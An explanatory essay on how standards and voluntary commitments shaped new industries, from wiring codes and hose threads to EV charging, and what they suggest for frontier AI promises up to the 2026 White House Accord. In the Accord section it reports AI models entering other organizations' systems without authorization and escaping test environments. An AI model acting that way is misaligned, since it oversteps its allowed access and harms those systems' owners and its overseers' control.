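# Standards and voluntary commitments in new technology industries, and what they teach about governing frontier AI

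## What standards and voluntary commitments are, and how they can affect a new industry

A standard is an agreed written specification of how to make a product, run a test or carry out a process. Firms follow it by choice unless a law or a contract requires them to. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a firm makes, alone or with others, without being legally required to. New industries have often relied on both before legislators wrote rules for them, and so have developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time).

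Anyone drafting or judging such a standard or commitment must first decide whether the industry needs standards at all, when to set them and who should write them. They must then decide how to hold firms to the rules, how to check compliance, what law should support them and how to measure their effect.

### Sprinklers, wiring and fire hoses

American fire protection at the end of the nineteenth century illustrates the problems that a lack of common standards can cause. Automatic sprinklers were good at putting out fires, but installers disagreed about the width of the pipes and the spacing of the heads. According to the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), nine different sprinkler standards were in use within 100 miles of Boston. Insurers were paying large claims for fires, so they had reason to care whether a sprinkler system would work. In 1895, a small group met in Boston to sort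 out the differences (*Growth, challenges, and milestones*, Fire & Safety Journal Americas, 2024). Its work led to a common set of installation rules and, on 6 November 1896, to the founding of NFPA.

Electric wiring also had competing rules. Histories usually count five American codes by the end of 1895. That count may be slightly off, because the booklet that delegates compared at the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules, held in New York in March 1896, contained five codes, two of which appear to have been English. The American codes still disagreed. Two of them allowed the thick copper wire of size 0000 to carry 175 amperes, and a third allowed 218. Arthur Kennelly, a consulting engineer, told the meeting that the lower figures kept a wire within about 18 °F of its normal temperature and the higher ones within about 25 °F, while a person could still grip a wire in summer at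 a rise of 36 °F. Both tables therefore left a margin, and a builder who followed the stricter one just paid for more copper. Delegates from electrical, insurance and architectural associations eventually voted unanimously to recommend a single set of rules, which appeared in 1897 as the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code*.

One of the insurers' delegates, William Henry Merrill, had inspected the electrical installations at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. According to Brady's *129 Years*, he then opened a small laboratory with $350 of equipment and signed its first test report on 24 March 1894. The laboratory grew into Underwriters Laboratories, or UL.

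Fire hoses took much longer to standardize. Hoses screw onto hydrants, and each hydrant manufacturer patented its own design, including the threads. By 1904 the United States had about 600 sizes and variations of hose coupling (Seck and Evans, 2004, *Major U.S. Cities Using National Standard Fire Hydrants*). On 7 February that year, a fire started in a basement in Baltimore's business district. Engine companies arrived by train from Washington within a few hours but could not attach their hoses to the hydrants. Crews kept coming from other cities, but only some of their hoses fitted. The fire burned for thirty hours and destroyed 1,526 buildings.

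It is hard to say how much of that loss the couplings caused. Seck and Evans say only that people commonly cite the threads as a factor, and Fire Engineering's *Baltimore 1904* adds that crews who could not connect drew water from barrels and natural waterways instead.

### Kinds of rule, and the bodies that write them

A *compatibility standard* lets separately made products work together. In 1905, for example, an NFPA committee fixed a standard hose thread, with seven and a half threads to the inch on a two-and-a-half-inch coupling. These measurements are useful almost entirely because everyone uses the same ones. A speaker at the fire chiefs' convention of 1890 had already proposed a resolution to the effect that the exact dimensions were "of far less importance than the question of having some one thread".

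A *safety standard* limits the harm that a product or activity may do. The wiring tables are an example. The figures in them matter a great deal, because a wire that carries too much current can set fire to a wall even if every electrician has agreed on the limit.

A *management process standard* specifies how an organization should run its work, including who inspects, how often, what records to keep, and how to handle risk. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) distinguish these from technical standards and give as an example ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The electrical trade had a forerunner in the early 1890s, when the National Electric Light Association, which represented the lighting companies, set up a committee to write instructions for inspecting and maintaining wiring as well as installing it.

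These labels describe what a standard specifies, which may differ from the motive behind it. The hose thread, for example, is a compatibility standard that people wanted for safety. A single firm's design that becomes the norm because most of the market adopts it is not a standard in the sense used here, since no one had to agree on it first. CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running computations on its chips, became the norm this way. A list of principles such as fairness or accountability is not a standard either, because, as Mueller and Yoo point out, it gives little guidance on how to develop or use a system.

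Unlike a standard, a voluntary commitment has a named party that has promised to do a particular thing. The party may promise to follow a standard or its own policy, such as a *safety framework*, in which an AI developer publishes which model capabilities will trigger which tests and safeguards. A party may keep its promise late or not at all. By 1917, for example, 897 American cities had agreed to adopt the national hose thread, but only 390 were using it.

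NFPA is a *standard-setting organization*, which writes standards but usually leaves enforcement to others. In the 1890s the enforcers were mostly insurers, and in some places the city. Insurers employed most of the inspectors, according to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor. Morris Mead of Pittsburgh's Bureau of Electricity urged the 1896 conference to seek the support of local ordinances, so that its rules would not be "set up as a picture to be looked at". A *legal backstop* is a law, regulator or court that can act when an industry's own rules fail.

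A *self-regulatory organization* is an industry-run body that writes and enforces rules for its members. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority does this for American securities brokers, overseen by a federal regulator. UL's early work was testing products, not writing a code or policing members. Its tests gave insurers and inspectors more reliable evidence than a manufacturer's word.

### How rules can speed growth

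Standards affect a new industry most directly by letting parts connect. Compatibility matters because of the *network effect*, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it or use things compatible with it. A city that adopts the national fire-hose thread gains little until its neighbours adopt it too. Similar reasoning applies to hydrogen fuelling and to the internet. Without a common specification, users pay for workarounds. The Bureau of Standards' *National Standard Hose Couplings and Fittings for Public Fire Service* (1917) describes a shipping company whose vessels had to carry five different hose connections to call at seven ports.

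Shared rules can enlarge a market even when products don't have to connect to each other. Electrical Contractor notes that when several incompatible wiring codes were in force, it was difficult to make products or write training manuals for the whole country. C. H. Wilmerding, president of the National Electric Light Association, complained to the 1896 conference that inspectors' changing requirements left central stations with large stocks of material they could no longer use. He wanted rules to stay the same for a while, though he did not expect any to last twenty years.

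Rules can also reassure buyers and insurers. Most customers cannot judge the wiring inside a wall, so they rely on a code and an inspector. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* makes a larger claim, that the Chicago fair helped show the world alternating current could be safe because it passed without a major electrical fire. This is the organization's own account of its origins, and it does not measure what happened to demand. There is better evidence that the sprinkler trade saw a link between rules and business. The contractors who founded an association in 1905 listed building up their business and the rules of NFPA as parts of the same objective, according to minutes quoted by the National Fire Sprinkler Association.

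Finally, a credible rule may prevent a ban. City officials in the 1890s had the power to forbid electrical equipment, and some were ready to use it. William Brophy told the 1896 conference that the head of Boston's wire department would face public condemnation if someone died on an exposed high-voltage conductor, so the department could not allow such conductors. A manufacturer facing such officials has good reason to want an accepted way of building the equipment safely. It is unclear whether the 1897 code prevented any bans, and nobody at the conference cited a case of a rule doing so.

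### How rules can slow it

The obvious drawback is cost. Francis Jones of the Postal Telegraph Company warned the same meeting that very high standards of insulation and wiring would "stagnate the whole business", as he believed the Board of Trade had done in London. He may have been right that such standards can hold back an industry, but his example is weak. Kennelly had just told the delegates that the newest British rules allowed wires to run hotter than either American table did. If London's rules had once held the industry back, regulators there had since loosened at least this one.

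*Lock-in* is the persistence of an early choice because switching has become too costly, and fire hose couplings are a good example. The fire chiefs' association voted for a national thread in 1875 and admitted three years later that nobody had carried it out. It later changed its recommendation from eight threads per inch to six, and then to seven and a half. By 1905, compatibility with installed equipment mattered more than strength. The Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory, thought six threads stronger, but New York owned an enormous stock of eight-thread fittings, and a thread of seven and a half would let cities modify more than 70 per cent of existing couplings cheaply. The fire-protection bodies therefore chose seven and a half. Cities were slow to adopt even this compromise. Only 287 of some 8,000 cities and towns had conforming equipment by 1914, and in 2004 Seck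 and Evans found hydrants that fully met the standard in 18 of the 48 largest cities.

Rules can also shut out newcomers. Alfred Stone, an architect at the 1896 conference, noticed that Westinghouse had a seat and Western Electric did not, and asked how the organizers had chosen. The conference decided to let manufacturers attend and speak, but not vote on the rules. It also removed references to particular makers' products from one section, after James Ayer of the lighting association argued that the code should describe a product so that rival makers could match it. Those were sensible precautions, but an industry without standards can be closed to newcomers too. Hydrant makers had used their incompatible threads to keep competitors out.

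### Growth and reduced harm are separate results

Some rules make an activity possible, and others restrain it. A common hose thread lets one city's fire engines use another city's hydrants, while a limit on current restrains what an electrician may do with a wire. A restraint can also be built into the equipment, so that nobody has to remember it. The draft wiring codes, for example, called for fuses that would melt before the current passed the wire's safe limit. Mueller and Yoo cite the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and others for the same idea in digital technology, where design choices can regulate what people do.

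Enabling and restraining rules can each promote both growth and safety. Safety rules can help sell wiring by reassuring buyers, and a standard thread that lets fire hoses connect can save buildings. It is therefore better to ask separately whether the industry grew and whether harm fell.

There are two reasons to expect a firm's interests to differ from those of the public or its industry. One is *external harm*, which falls on people outside a transaction and which the firm that causes it does not fully pay for. A warehouse owner decides how much to spend on fire precautions with his own property in mind, yet the Baltimore fire, which began in one company's basement, burned out some 2,500 businesses. The other is *free-riding*, which means enjoying the good name or safety that others pay for without sharing the cost. Brophy described Boston contractors who wired buildings for less than the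 cost of doing it properly and hid the work from inspectors. They profited from whatever trust careful firms had earned for electric light, and an accident in one of their buildings would damage that trust for everybody. A badge that no one checked would have appealed to these contractors because of *adverse selection*, a scheme's tendency to attract the least deserving firms, since they most need its good name.

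A rule can thus help an industry grow without reducing the danger. A uniform wiring table would have given manufacturers a national market whether it set the limit at 175 amperes, at 218, or high enough to scorch the insulation, but the number of buildings that burned depended on which limit was chosen.

A standard can also benefit the public while offering little to the firms that make the product. A common hydrant thread opened no obvious new market for hydrant makers, and it removed the incompatible threads that had protected them from competition. It benefited people whose buildings were on fire, often some distance from the city that had paid for the change. Some cities converted only after a major fire of their own. Oakland, California, was still using three-inch hydrant connections in October 1991, when engines from neighbouring departments arrived at a hillside fire with standard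 two-and-a-half-inch couplings and could not connect. Twenty-five people died in that fire, from several causes besides the hydrants, and the city then replaced all of its hydrants.

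## Establish what frontier AI developers have promised

Between July 2023 and December 2026, frontier AI developers made or endorsed five sets of joint promises, and many also published their own safety frameworks. The same few companies appear repeatedly. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google runs the laboratory Google DeepMind. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI also develop models, and Nvidia designs the chips that most of these companies use.

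When American cities agreed to adopt the national hose thread, anyone with a gauge could check which ones had done it. Most promises about AI are harder to check, and how hard depends on the wording.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, President Biden's administration announced that seven companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. The first was to have their own staff and outside experts *red-team* models, which means attacking them to find out what harm they could do. These tests would cover biological, chemical and cyber risks, among others. The companies also agreed to protect unreleased models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy to get the model), encourage outsiders to report flaws, and publish reports on what new models could and could not do. They would develop watermarks or other ways for people to recognize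 AI-generated sound and pictures.

The remaining three commitments were looser. The companies would "work toward" sharing information about risks with each other and with governments, give priority to research on problems such as bias and privacy, and build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges. It would be hard to prove that a company had broken any of these. For example, a company that has shared no information so far could still be working toward sharing it.

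The White House set no deadlines for the commitments and named nobody to check compliance. The companies said they intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. That condition does not depend on who is president, so the commitments did not end when Biden left office in January 2025.

The companies' promise to share information included setting up or joining a forum to develop shared safety standards. Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. They wanted it to support safety research, identify good practice, share knowledge with governments and academics, and encourage useful applications of AI. Members had to develop frontier models and show a strong commitment to making them safe, though the founders didn't say how they would judge that commitment. The Forum publishes guidance and helps its members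 exchange information. It does not punish them, so it is closer to NFPA than to a self-regulatory organization.

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The next joint promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, had a deadline. On 21 May 2024, the first day of an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed. The British press release, carried in FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments*, lists a wider group than the White House had gathered, including Zhipu.ai from China and two organizations from the United Arab Emirates.

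Each company that had not already published a safety framework promised to do so before the AI summit in France, which opened in February 2025. In it, the company would set thresholds at which severe risks, without adequate safeguards, would be "deemed intolerable", and explain how it measured its models' risks and meant to keep them below those thresholds. If no safeguard could keep a risk below the threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

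This is the only joint promise with a condition under which a company must give up a product. But each company chooses its own threshold, with input from bodies such as its home government "as appropriate", and then judges whether a model has crossed it. A company could technically keep the promise by choosing a threshold that no model was likely to reach. The duty to publish is much easier to check, because anyone could see whether a company's framework was on its website by the opening of the French summit.

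### What the first safety frameworks contained

Three companies wrote frameworks before the Seoul summit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Level 3 applied to models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or that could act on their own to a limited degree. These models would need tighter security and tougher tests before release. Anthropic also promised to retest models during training after each roughly fourfold increase in effective computing power, and to pause training if a model's abilities outran the safeguards.

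OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its *Preparedness Framework*, under which it would score models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, the ability to act autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing it only if it scored high or lower. A model could score high if it let someone with basic training in a relevant field create a chemical or biological threat. Testers can assess this only by running experiments with people or asking experts for a judgement, so two careful teams could reach different answers about the same model.

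Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published a few days before the summit, defined "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. If a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, Google would either pause the model's development or deployment, or apply additional protocols, so Google could comply without pausing.

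Meta published its framework in February 2025, shortly before the French summit. In it, Meta said it would stop developing a model whose risk it judged critical and could not reduce, and would not release one whose risk it judged high.

In all four cases, the company set the thresholds, ran or commissioned the tests, and decided what the results meant. It could also rewrite the document, and companies have since done so, weakening it in places.

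### Testing by the government before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. According to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), an NPR report, the order also states that nothing in the testing scheme authorizes compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Because the order is a government request, a company that refuses breaks no promise unless it has separately agreed to the testing.

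In August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House to clear up confusion about how the government would treat frontier models. Nobody has published the terms, so outsiders cannot judge whether a company has kept to them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

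On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" means AI in general, and Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term the same day. The Accord followed a series of accidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into other organizations' systems without authorization, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed that models under test had reached beyond their test environments.

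Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had made the promises of 2023 and 2024.

The Accord fits on one page, with signatures on a second. It has four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
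2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Readers disagree about whether this amounts to a promise. The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States objects that no one can ever show such a statement to be false. On this reading, the companies use "will" only when they agree to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

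The objection is fair for the list of layers, but a later sentence does make a promise. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories call the controls and audits critical, whether or not the law requires them, and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The bigger difficulty is that they left words such as "robust" and "independent" undefined.

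There is no penalty for breaking the agreement. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the signatories did not assign a federal agency to supervise compliance, set up a certification scheme or specify what an auditor must test. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters it was "a start", and the signatories themselves acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later.

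Two months later, on 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories, with SpaceX listed in xAI's place. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the White House statement that followed, which gives deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord.

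Press accounts make these commitments sound firmer than they are. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. The news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), more accurately describes them as official deadlines under a nonbinding accord.

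The deadlines are also in an odd order, because companies must hire an auditor a month before they need to have minimum standards for it to audit. An auditor hired early could help write those standards, but would then be assessing its own work. The government's advisers may not report until after both deadlines. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and commissioned a study of AI risks, including model control and accountability, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). If its 120-day window runs from that date, it closes on 12 February 2027.

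### The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, King Charles III hosted AI executives at Buckingham Palace to launch ten principles. They are named after the Scottish house where he had first gathered the industry in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, ran the confidential discussions that produced them. In its announcement, carried in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the foundation states that the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system.

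The principles are mostly about values. Under them, AI should serve people and the environment and be "safe, honest and transparent by design", and humans should make any decision to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or liberty. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes the principle that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", which does not specify how large each party's share is. The most specific passage calls for international agreement on red lines for biological weapons, AI that copies itself, and attacks on critical systems, which is a task more for governments than for the companies present.

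It is unclear whether any company signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, refers to "signatories" and says it is unclear whether the principles are binding. Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026), from a minor website, says the companies helped draft the principles and agreed to them without formally signing. The two accounts are compatible if "signatories" loosely means companies that agreed to the principles. Either way, the companies endorsed a list of principles, but no one has reported that any of them committed to a specific action by a specific date.

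### The promises side by side

| Promise | Who made it | Deadline | Who checks | Stated penalty for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI; later Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | None | Nobody named | None |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI; Amazon and Meta from May 2024 | None | Nobody outside the Forum | None at its founding |
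| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai | A published framework before the French summit of February 2025 | The company, which is to be open about how it carries out the commitments | None |
| Company safety frameworks, from September 2023 | Each company for itself | Varies | Mainly the company's own staff, managers and board | None from outside the company |
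| White House Accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | An internal team, an auditor the company hires, and a committee of its own board | None |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Endorsed by companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI | None | Nobody | None |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI took part in all of these. xAI did not join the 2023 commitments but did join at Seoul. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, is not on any of the lists.

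### Two promises, marked up

Companies cite these promises in arguments about legislation. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, for example, lists frontier developers' adoption of "White House voluntary commitments" among the existing building blocks of a safety framework. The value of that adoption depends on what the commitments, as written, oblige a company to do.

One of the more concrete commitments of 2023 was to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report was to cover the safety tests, the model's significant limitations, its effects on society, and the results of adversarial testing. The Accord similarly commits a company to working with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether its controls "are operating as intended".

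| | Report on each new model (2023) | Outside assessment of controls (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider could test | Whether a report exists and covers the listed subjects | Whether the company has hired an auditor by 31 December, if it discloses this |
| Left to the firm's judgement | Which releases are "significant"; which findings about dangerous capabilities it is responsible to publish | Which auditor to hire; what it intends the controls to achieve |
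| Undefined | Which models are in scope; when a report is due | What makes an auditor independent; what the auditor may see; how often it reports; whether anyone outside the company sees the results |

The 2023 promise applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text gave GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading models of the time, as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the promise covers almost every leading model released since. If it means the day of release, a company whose new model is only the second best in the world doesn't have to publish a report. Even so, this is the easier of the two promises to check, because anyone can look for a public report and read it.

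The Accord's phrase "as intended" creates a more serious problem, because it lets an auditor judge a control by the company's own aims instead of an independent safety standard. Suppose a company scans its logs for signs that a model is hacking, and the scan catches one attempt in ten. If the company never intended it to catch more, an auditor could truthfully report that the control was operating as intended. The White House's December statement gives the auditor a different job, "to monitor model safety", which could mean far more, and companies can cite whichever version suits them.

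Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, also sees a giant loophole in the Accord's independent assessments (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Schellman sells AI assessments, so it has a commercial interest in stricter ones.

A promise could be easier to test without being much longer. Each company could promise to publish, by 31 December, its auditor's name and any other business the two do together. It could also promise to publish, by a fixed date, the auditor's opinion on whether its controls meet a named standard. Companies could do the first part now, but the second has to wait until somebody writes the standard.

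## Decide whether the industry needs standards in order to grow

A standard for AI audits would take time and money to write, so its supporters will have to persuade somebody to pay for it. Companies are easiest to persuade when a standard will help their industry grow. Whether a standard would do that depends on what is holding the industry back.

Some legal scholars argue that a new industry may need its own rules to grow, as well as to prevent accidents. Investors in pipelines or filling stations want rules that will last, while engineers who are still learning about a technology want room to change them. An industry body can offer some of both by revising its standards on a schedule. It can also write rules where no government has done so, which may reassure a town that would otherwise impose a ban. If several bodies write competing standards, firms can choose the one that works best.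 When producers, carriers and sellers are each waiting for the others to invest, common standards can help them start together.

The same scholars say that governments usually have to help, by prompting work on standards, settling conflicts between them and filling gaps. They test the argument mainly on hydrogen fuel and the internet, with shorter accounts of shale gas and AI. In each case it helps to ask what customers or suppliers could not do without the standard, and whether the industry grew once they had it.

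### Hydrogen cars in California

A fuel-cell car makes electricity from hydrogen and can refuel only at a special station. In 2005 Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger of California published a plan for a "Hydrogen Highway" of such stations. The first phase called for 50 to 100 stations and 1,200 vehicles by 2010, and later phases for 250 stations and, eventually, 20,000 vehicles. The state spent about $125 million, and years later there were about 50 stations and 9,000 vehicles.

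The safety rules were late too. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) spent almost a decade on a hydrogen code, which it issued in 2011, after the first phase should have ended. California did not adopt the code until 2014. Until then, anyone building a station had to work out with local officials what would count as safe. Stations could also differ in their equipment, which may have contributed to the frequent outages that drivers complained about.

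The figures give the explanation some support. California reached only a fifth of its eventual target for stations but nearly half of its target for vehicles, and a fire code can delay only the stations. But station owners also did not want to build before there were cars to serve, and drivers did not want cars they could not refuel.

Missing standards are a less convincing explanation for what happened next. In 2015 the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, a federal research centre, concluded that codes and standards covered all the key aspects of hydrogen stations. By 2022 organizations around the world had published 393 hydrogen standards. California authorized another $169 million in 2020 to open 111 stations. Carmakers still cut production of fuel-cell cars and turned to battery cars. The standards may have come too late to save the technology, but one state's history cannot show that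 earlier standards would have saved it.

Competing standards sometimes made installers' work harder. The Compressed Gas Association, another standard-setting organization, complained that NFPA's rules on how far a hydrogen tank must stand from other structures were unclear. It published its own position and asked installers to follow it, which left them with two documents to reconcile. NFPA changed the distances in 2016, using risk models from a federal laboratory. The change may have improved the rule, but it is uncertain whether the complaint prompted it.

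The main rival explanation is that battery cars were a better buy. The Electrification Coalition (2026), which campaigns for electric cars, attributes the American market's growth to decades of better vehicles and cheaper batteries, together with federal money for chargers, supply chains and buyers. That would explain why battery cars sold, though a proper test would compare the cost of owning the two kinds of car.

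Sales of electric cars also grew before carmakers agreed on a fast-charging standard. Sales in American metropolitan areas, including plug-in hybrids, rose from about 14,000 in 2011 to 140,000 in 2015 (Li, 2019, *Compatibility and Investment in the U.S. Electric Vehicle Market*). During those years, carmakers used three incompatible fast-charging systems. Drivers could put up with this because every electric car could charge from an ordinary socket, and the slower public chargers used the same plug for every make. In one project that tracked about 5,800 drivers, only 22 per cent of charging took place away from home.

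Battery cars seem to have outsold hydrogen cars more because of cheaper batteries and home charging than because of missing standards. Missing standards probably did delay some hydrogen stations, and they may have hurt hydrogen cars more than battery cars because hydrogen drivers couldn't refuel at home.

### The internet and shale gas

The internet had a much clearer need for a standard. It joins networks that different organizations run, and computers on different networks can reach each other only if they follow the same rules for addressing and sending data. Those rules, called TCP/IP, came out of work that university contractors began for the American military's research agency in 1968. Volunteer engineers later took over most of the writing of internet standards. Browsers, websites and the companies that built them all relied on these shared rules.

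The internet needed a common protocol, but not necessarily this one. The International Organization for Standardization had a rival design, and there might still have been an internet if that design had won. Competition between the two may have helped engineers find the better one. But users benefited from connection only when most networks ran the same protocol, so a long contest would have delayed that benefit. The internet is also an imperfect example of an industry getting started by regulating itself, because the government had paid for the early network.

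Shale gas depended far less on common standards. Companies extract it by hydraulic fracturing, pumping fluid underground at high pressure to crack the rock. Production boomed from the mid-2000s, when states had few environmental rules for the new method. Some alarmed local governments passed bans or moratoriums. Others allowed drilling, and regulators later copied many of the American Petroleum Institute's standards into their own rules, including those for building wells that do not leak, storing waste and preventing explosions.

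The scholars who think early standards were needed suggest that courts and officials would have been more favorable to bans if the industry had had no rules of its own. They may be right, but to show it they would need to find a judge or a council that took the standards into account. Congress also helped the companies by exempting fracturing from the Safe Drinking Water Act after a federal appeals court ruled that the act covered it. Because the boom began before most of the rules, the standards can at most have protected growth that was already under way.

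### A common railway gauge

Histories like these make it hard to separate a standard's effect from everything else that was going on. The 1886 conversion of the American South's railways is a cleaner test.

Most Southern railways had rails five feet apart, while nearly all railways elsewhere used four feet eight and a half inches. Where the two met, workers had to lift each car and swap its wheel assemblies, or move the goods to another car. Over about 36 hours beginning on 31 May 1886, crews moved one rail three inches inwards along some 13,000 miles of track. The new gauge of four feet nine inches was close enough to the northern one for trains to run straight through.

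Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, used freight records from 1883 to 1890 for 52 routes between four Northern ports and thirteen Southern cities. He compared railways with steamships, which had never had to stop for a change of gauge, before and after the conversion, and he compared short routes with long ones. Swapping wheels cost the same whatever the length of the journey, so removing that cost should have helped rail most on short routes. Rail did gain on ships after the conversion, mainly on short routes, and any other explanation would have to account for both the timing and the distances.

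Gross found such a gain on shorter routes, but it disappeared at about 700 to 750 miles. The railways' share of freight rose from 40 to 56 per cent on the shortest quarter of the routes. On the longest quarter, it fell from 23 to 19 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance.

But total freight grew no faster on the short routes than on the long ones, at least up to 1890. The railways took business from steamships, but there was no sign that the common gauge had increased the total. Gross found price lists for 36 of the routes, and the few price changes in the year or so after the conversion were small increases.

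The likely reason is that the railways and steamship lines belonged to a cartel, the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, which fixed prices and divided up the traffic. In Gross's model, competing carriers would have passed some of their savings on to customers, who would then have shipped more goods. But the records cover only a few years after the conversion, and new trade may have taken longer to develop.

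The cartel may also have made the conversion possible, since its meetings gave the railways a place to agree on a date. A railway in the middle of the region had nothing to gain by converting alone, because that would have cut it off from its neighbours. One company spent about 1.6 times as much on converting as its breaks in gauge had been costing it directly each year, so it could have recovered the money in less than two years. The difficulty of coordinating therefore probably explains the delay better than the expense does.

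Other industries can solve this problem without fixing prices. Railways in other regions had already moved to the standard gauge, and two major lines into the South, the Illinois Central and the Mobile & Ohio, converted before the cartel's members did. Still, firms' enthusiasm for a standard doesn't prove that everyone will benefit from it. Share prices suggest that investors expected a windfall for the Southern railways. The railways' customers benefited from through trains but did not get lower prices.

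### Two charging networks

Compatibility can also change how much firms invest. Suppose carmaker A owns 60 charging stations, carmaker B owns 40, and neither company's cars can use the other's stations. If the networks become compatible, every driver can use all 100, so A's drivers gain 40 stations and B's gain 60. The gains are smaller if the two companies have built in the same places. If 25 of B's stations each stand next to a different one of A's, A's drivers gain only 15 new places to charge and B's gain 35.

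Now suppose A is deciding whether to build one more station. The station would cost $150,000, and A and B each make $10,000 on every extra car they sell. While the networks are separate, the new station might bring A 20 more buyers, of whom 12 would otherwise have bought from B and 8 would have bought petrol cars. A earns $200,000, so it builds the station. But B loses $120,000, so the two companies together gain only $80,000 from a station that cost $150,000.

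Once the networks are compatible, the station makes both companies' cars more attractive. It might attract 20 buyers of petrol cars, with 10 going to each company. Together the companies would earn $200,000, which is more than the station costs, but A's share would be only $100,000, so A does not build it. A might build it if it could also earn more than $50,000 by charging B's drivers to use the station.

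Companies may therefore build too many stations when networks are separate, as they try to take customers from each other, and too few when networks are shared. Which problem is worse depends on the market.

Li estimated how a single fast-charging standard would have changed the electric car market in the United States. The data covered new-car registrations in 365 metropolitan areas from 2011 to 2015, and the location and type of each charging station. Li measured how much buyers cared about price and chargers by looking at how sales responded when government subsidies changed the cost of cars or charging stations. The timing of those subsidies depended largely on accidents of lawmaking, so they are a better guide than ordinary price changes, which may follow demand. Li then simulated the same market with a single standard, letting BMW, Nissan and Tesla choose again how many stations to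 build and where.

In the simulation, carmakers sold about 100,000 more electric cars, an increase of 20.8 per cent, and buyers were better off by about $500 million. The companies built about 50 fewer charging locations, a drop of 2.8 per cent. They also had less reason to build in the same places as each other. When Li kept the number of stations fixed but let the companies move them, the number of metropolitan areas with at least one station rose from 179 to 339.

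Nissan lost about $200 million. Its cars had a short range, but it had the largest fast-charging network, and under a common standard its rivals' customers could use that network too. The whole reduction in stations came from Nissan. Tesla's drivers did well because their cars could go about 200 miles on a charge and reach almost any station. Most other electric cars could go only about 80 miles, not far enough to get from one Tesla station to the next. Li suggests that losses like Nissan's may explain why the industry had not agreed on a standard by itself.

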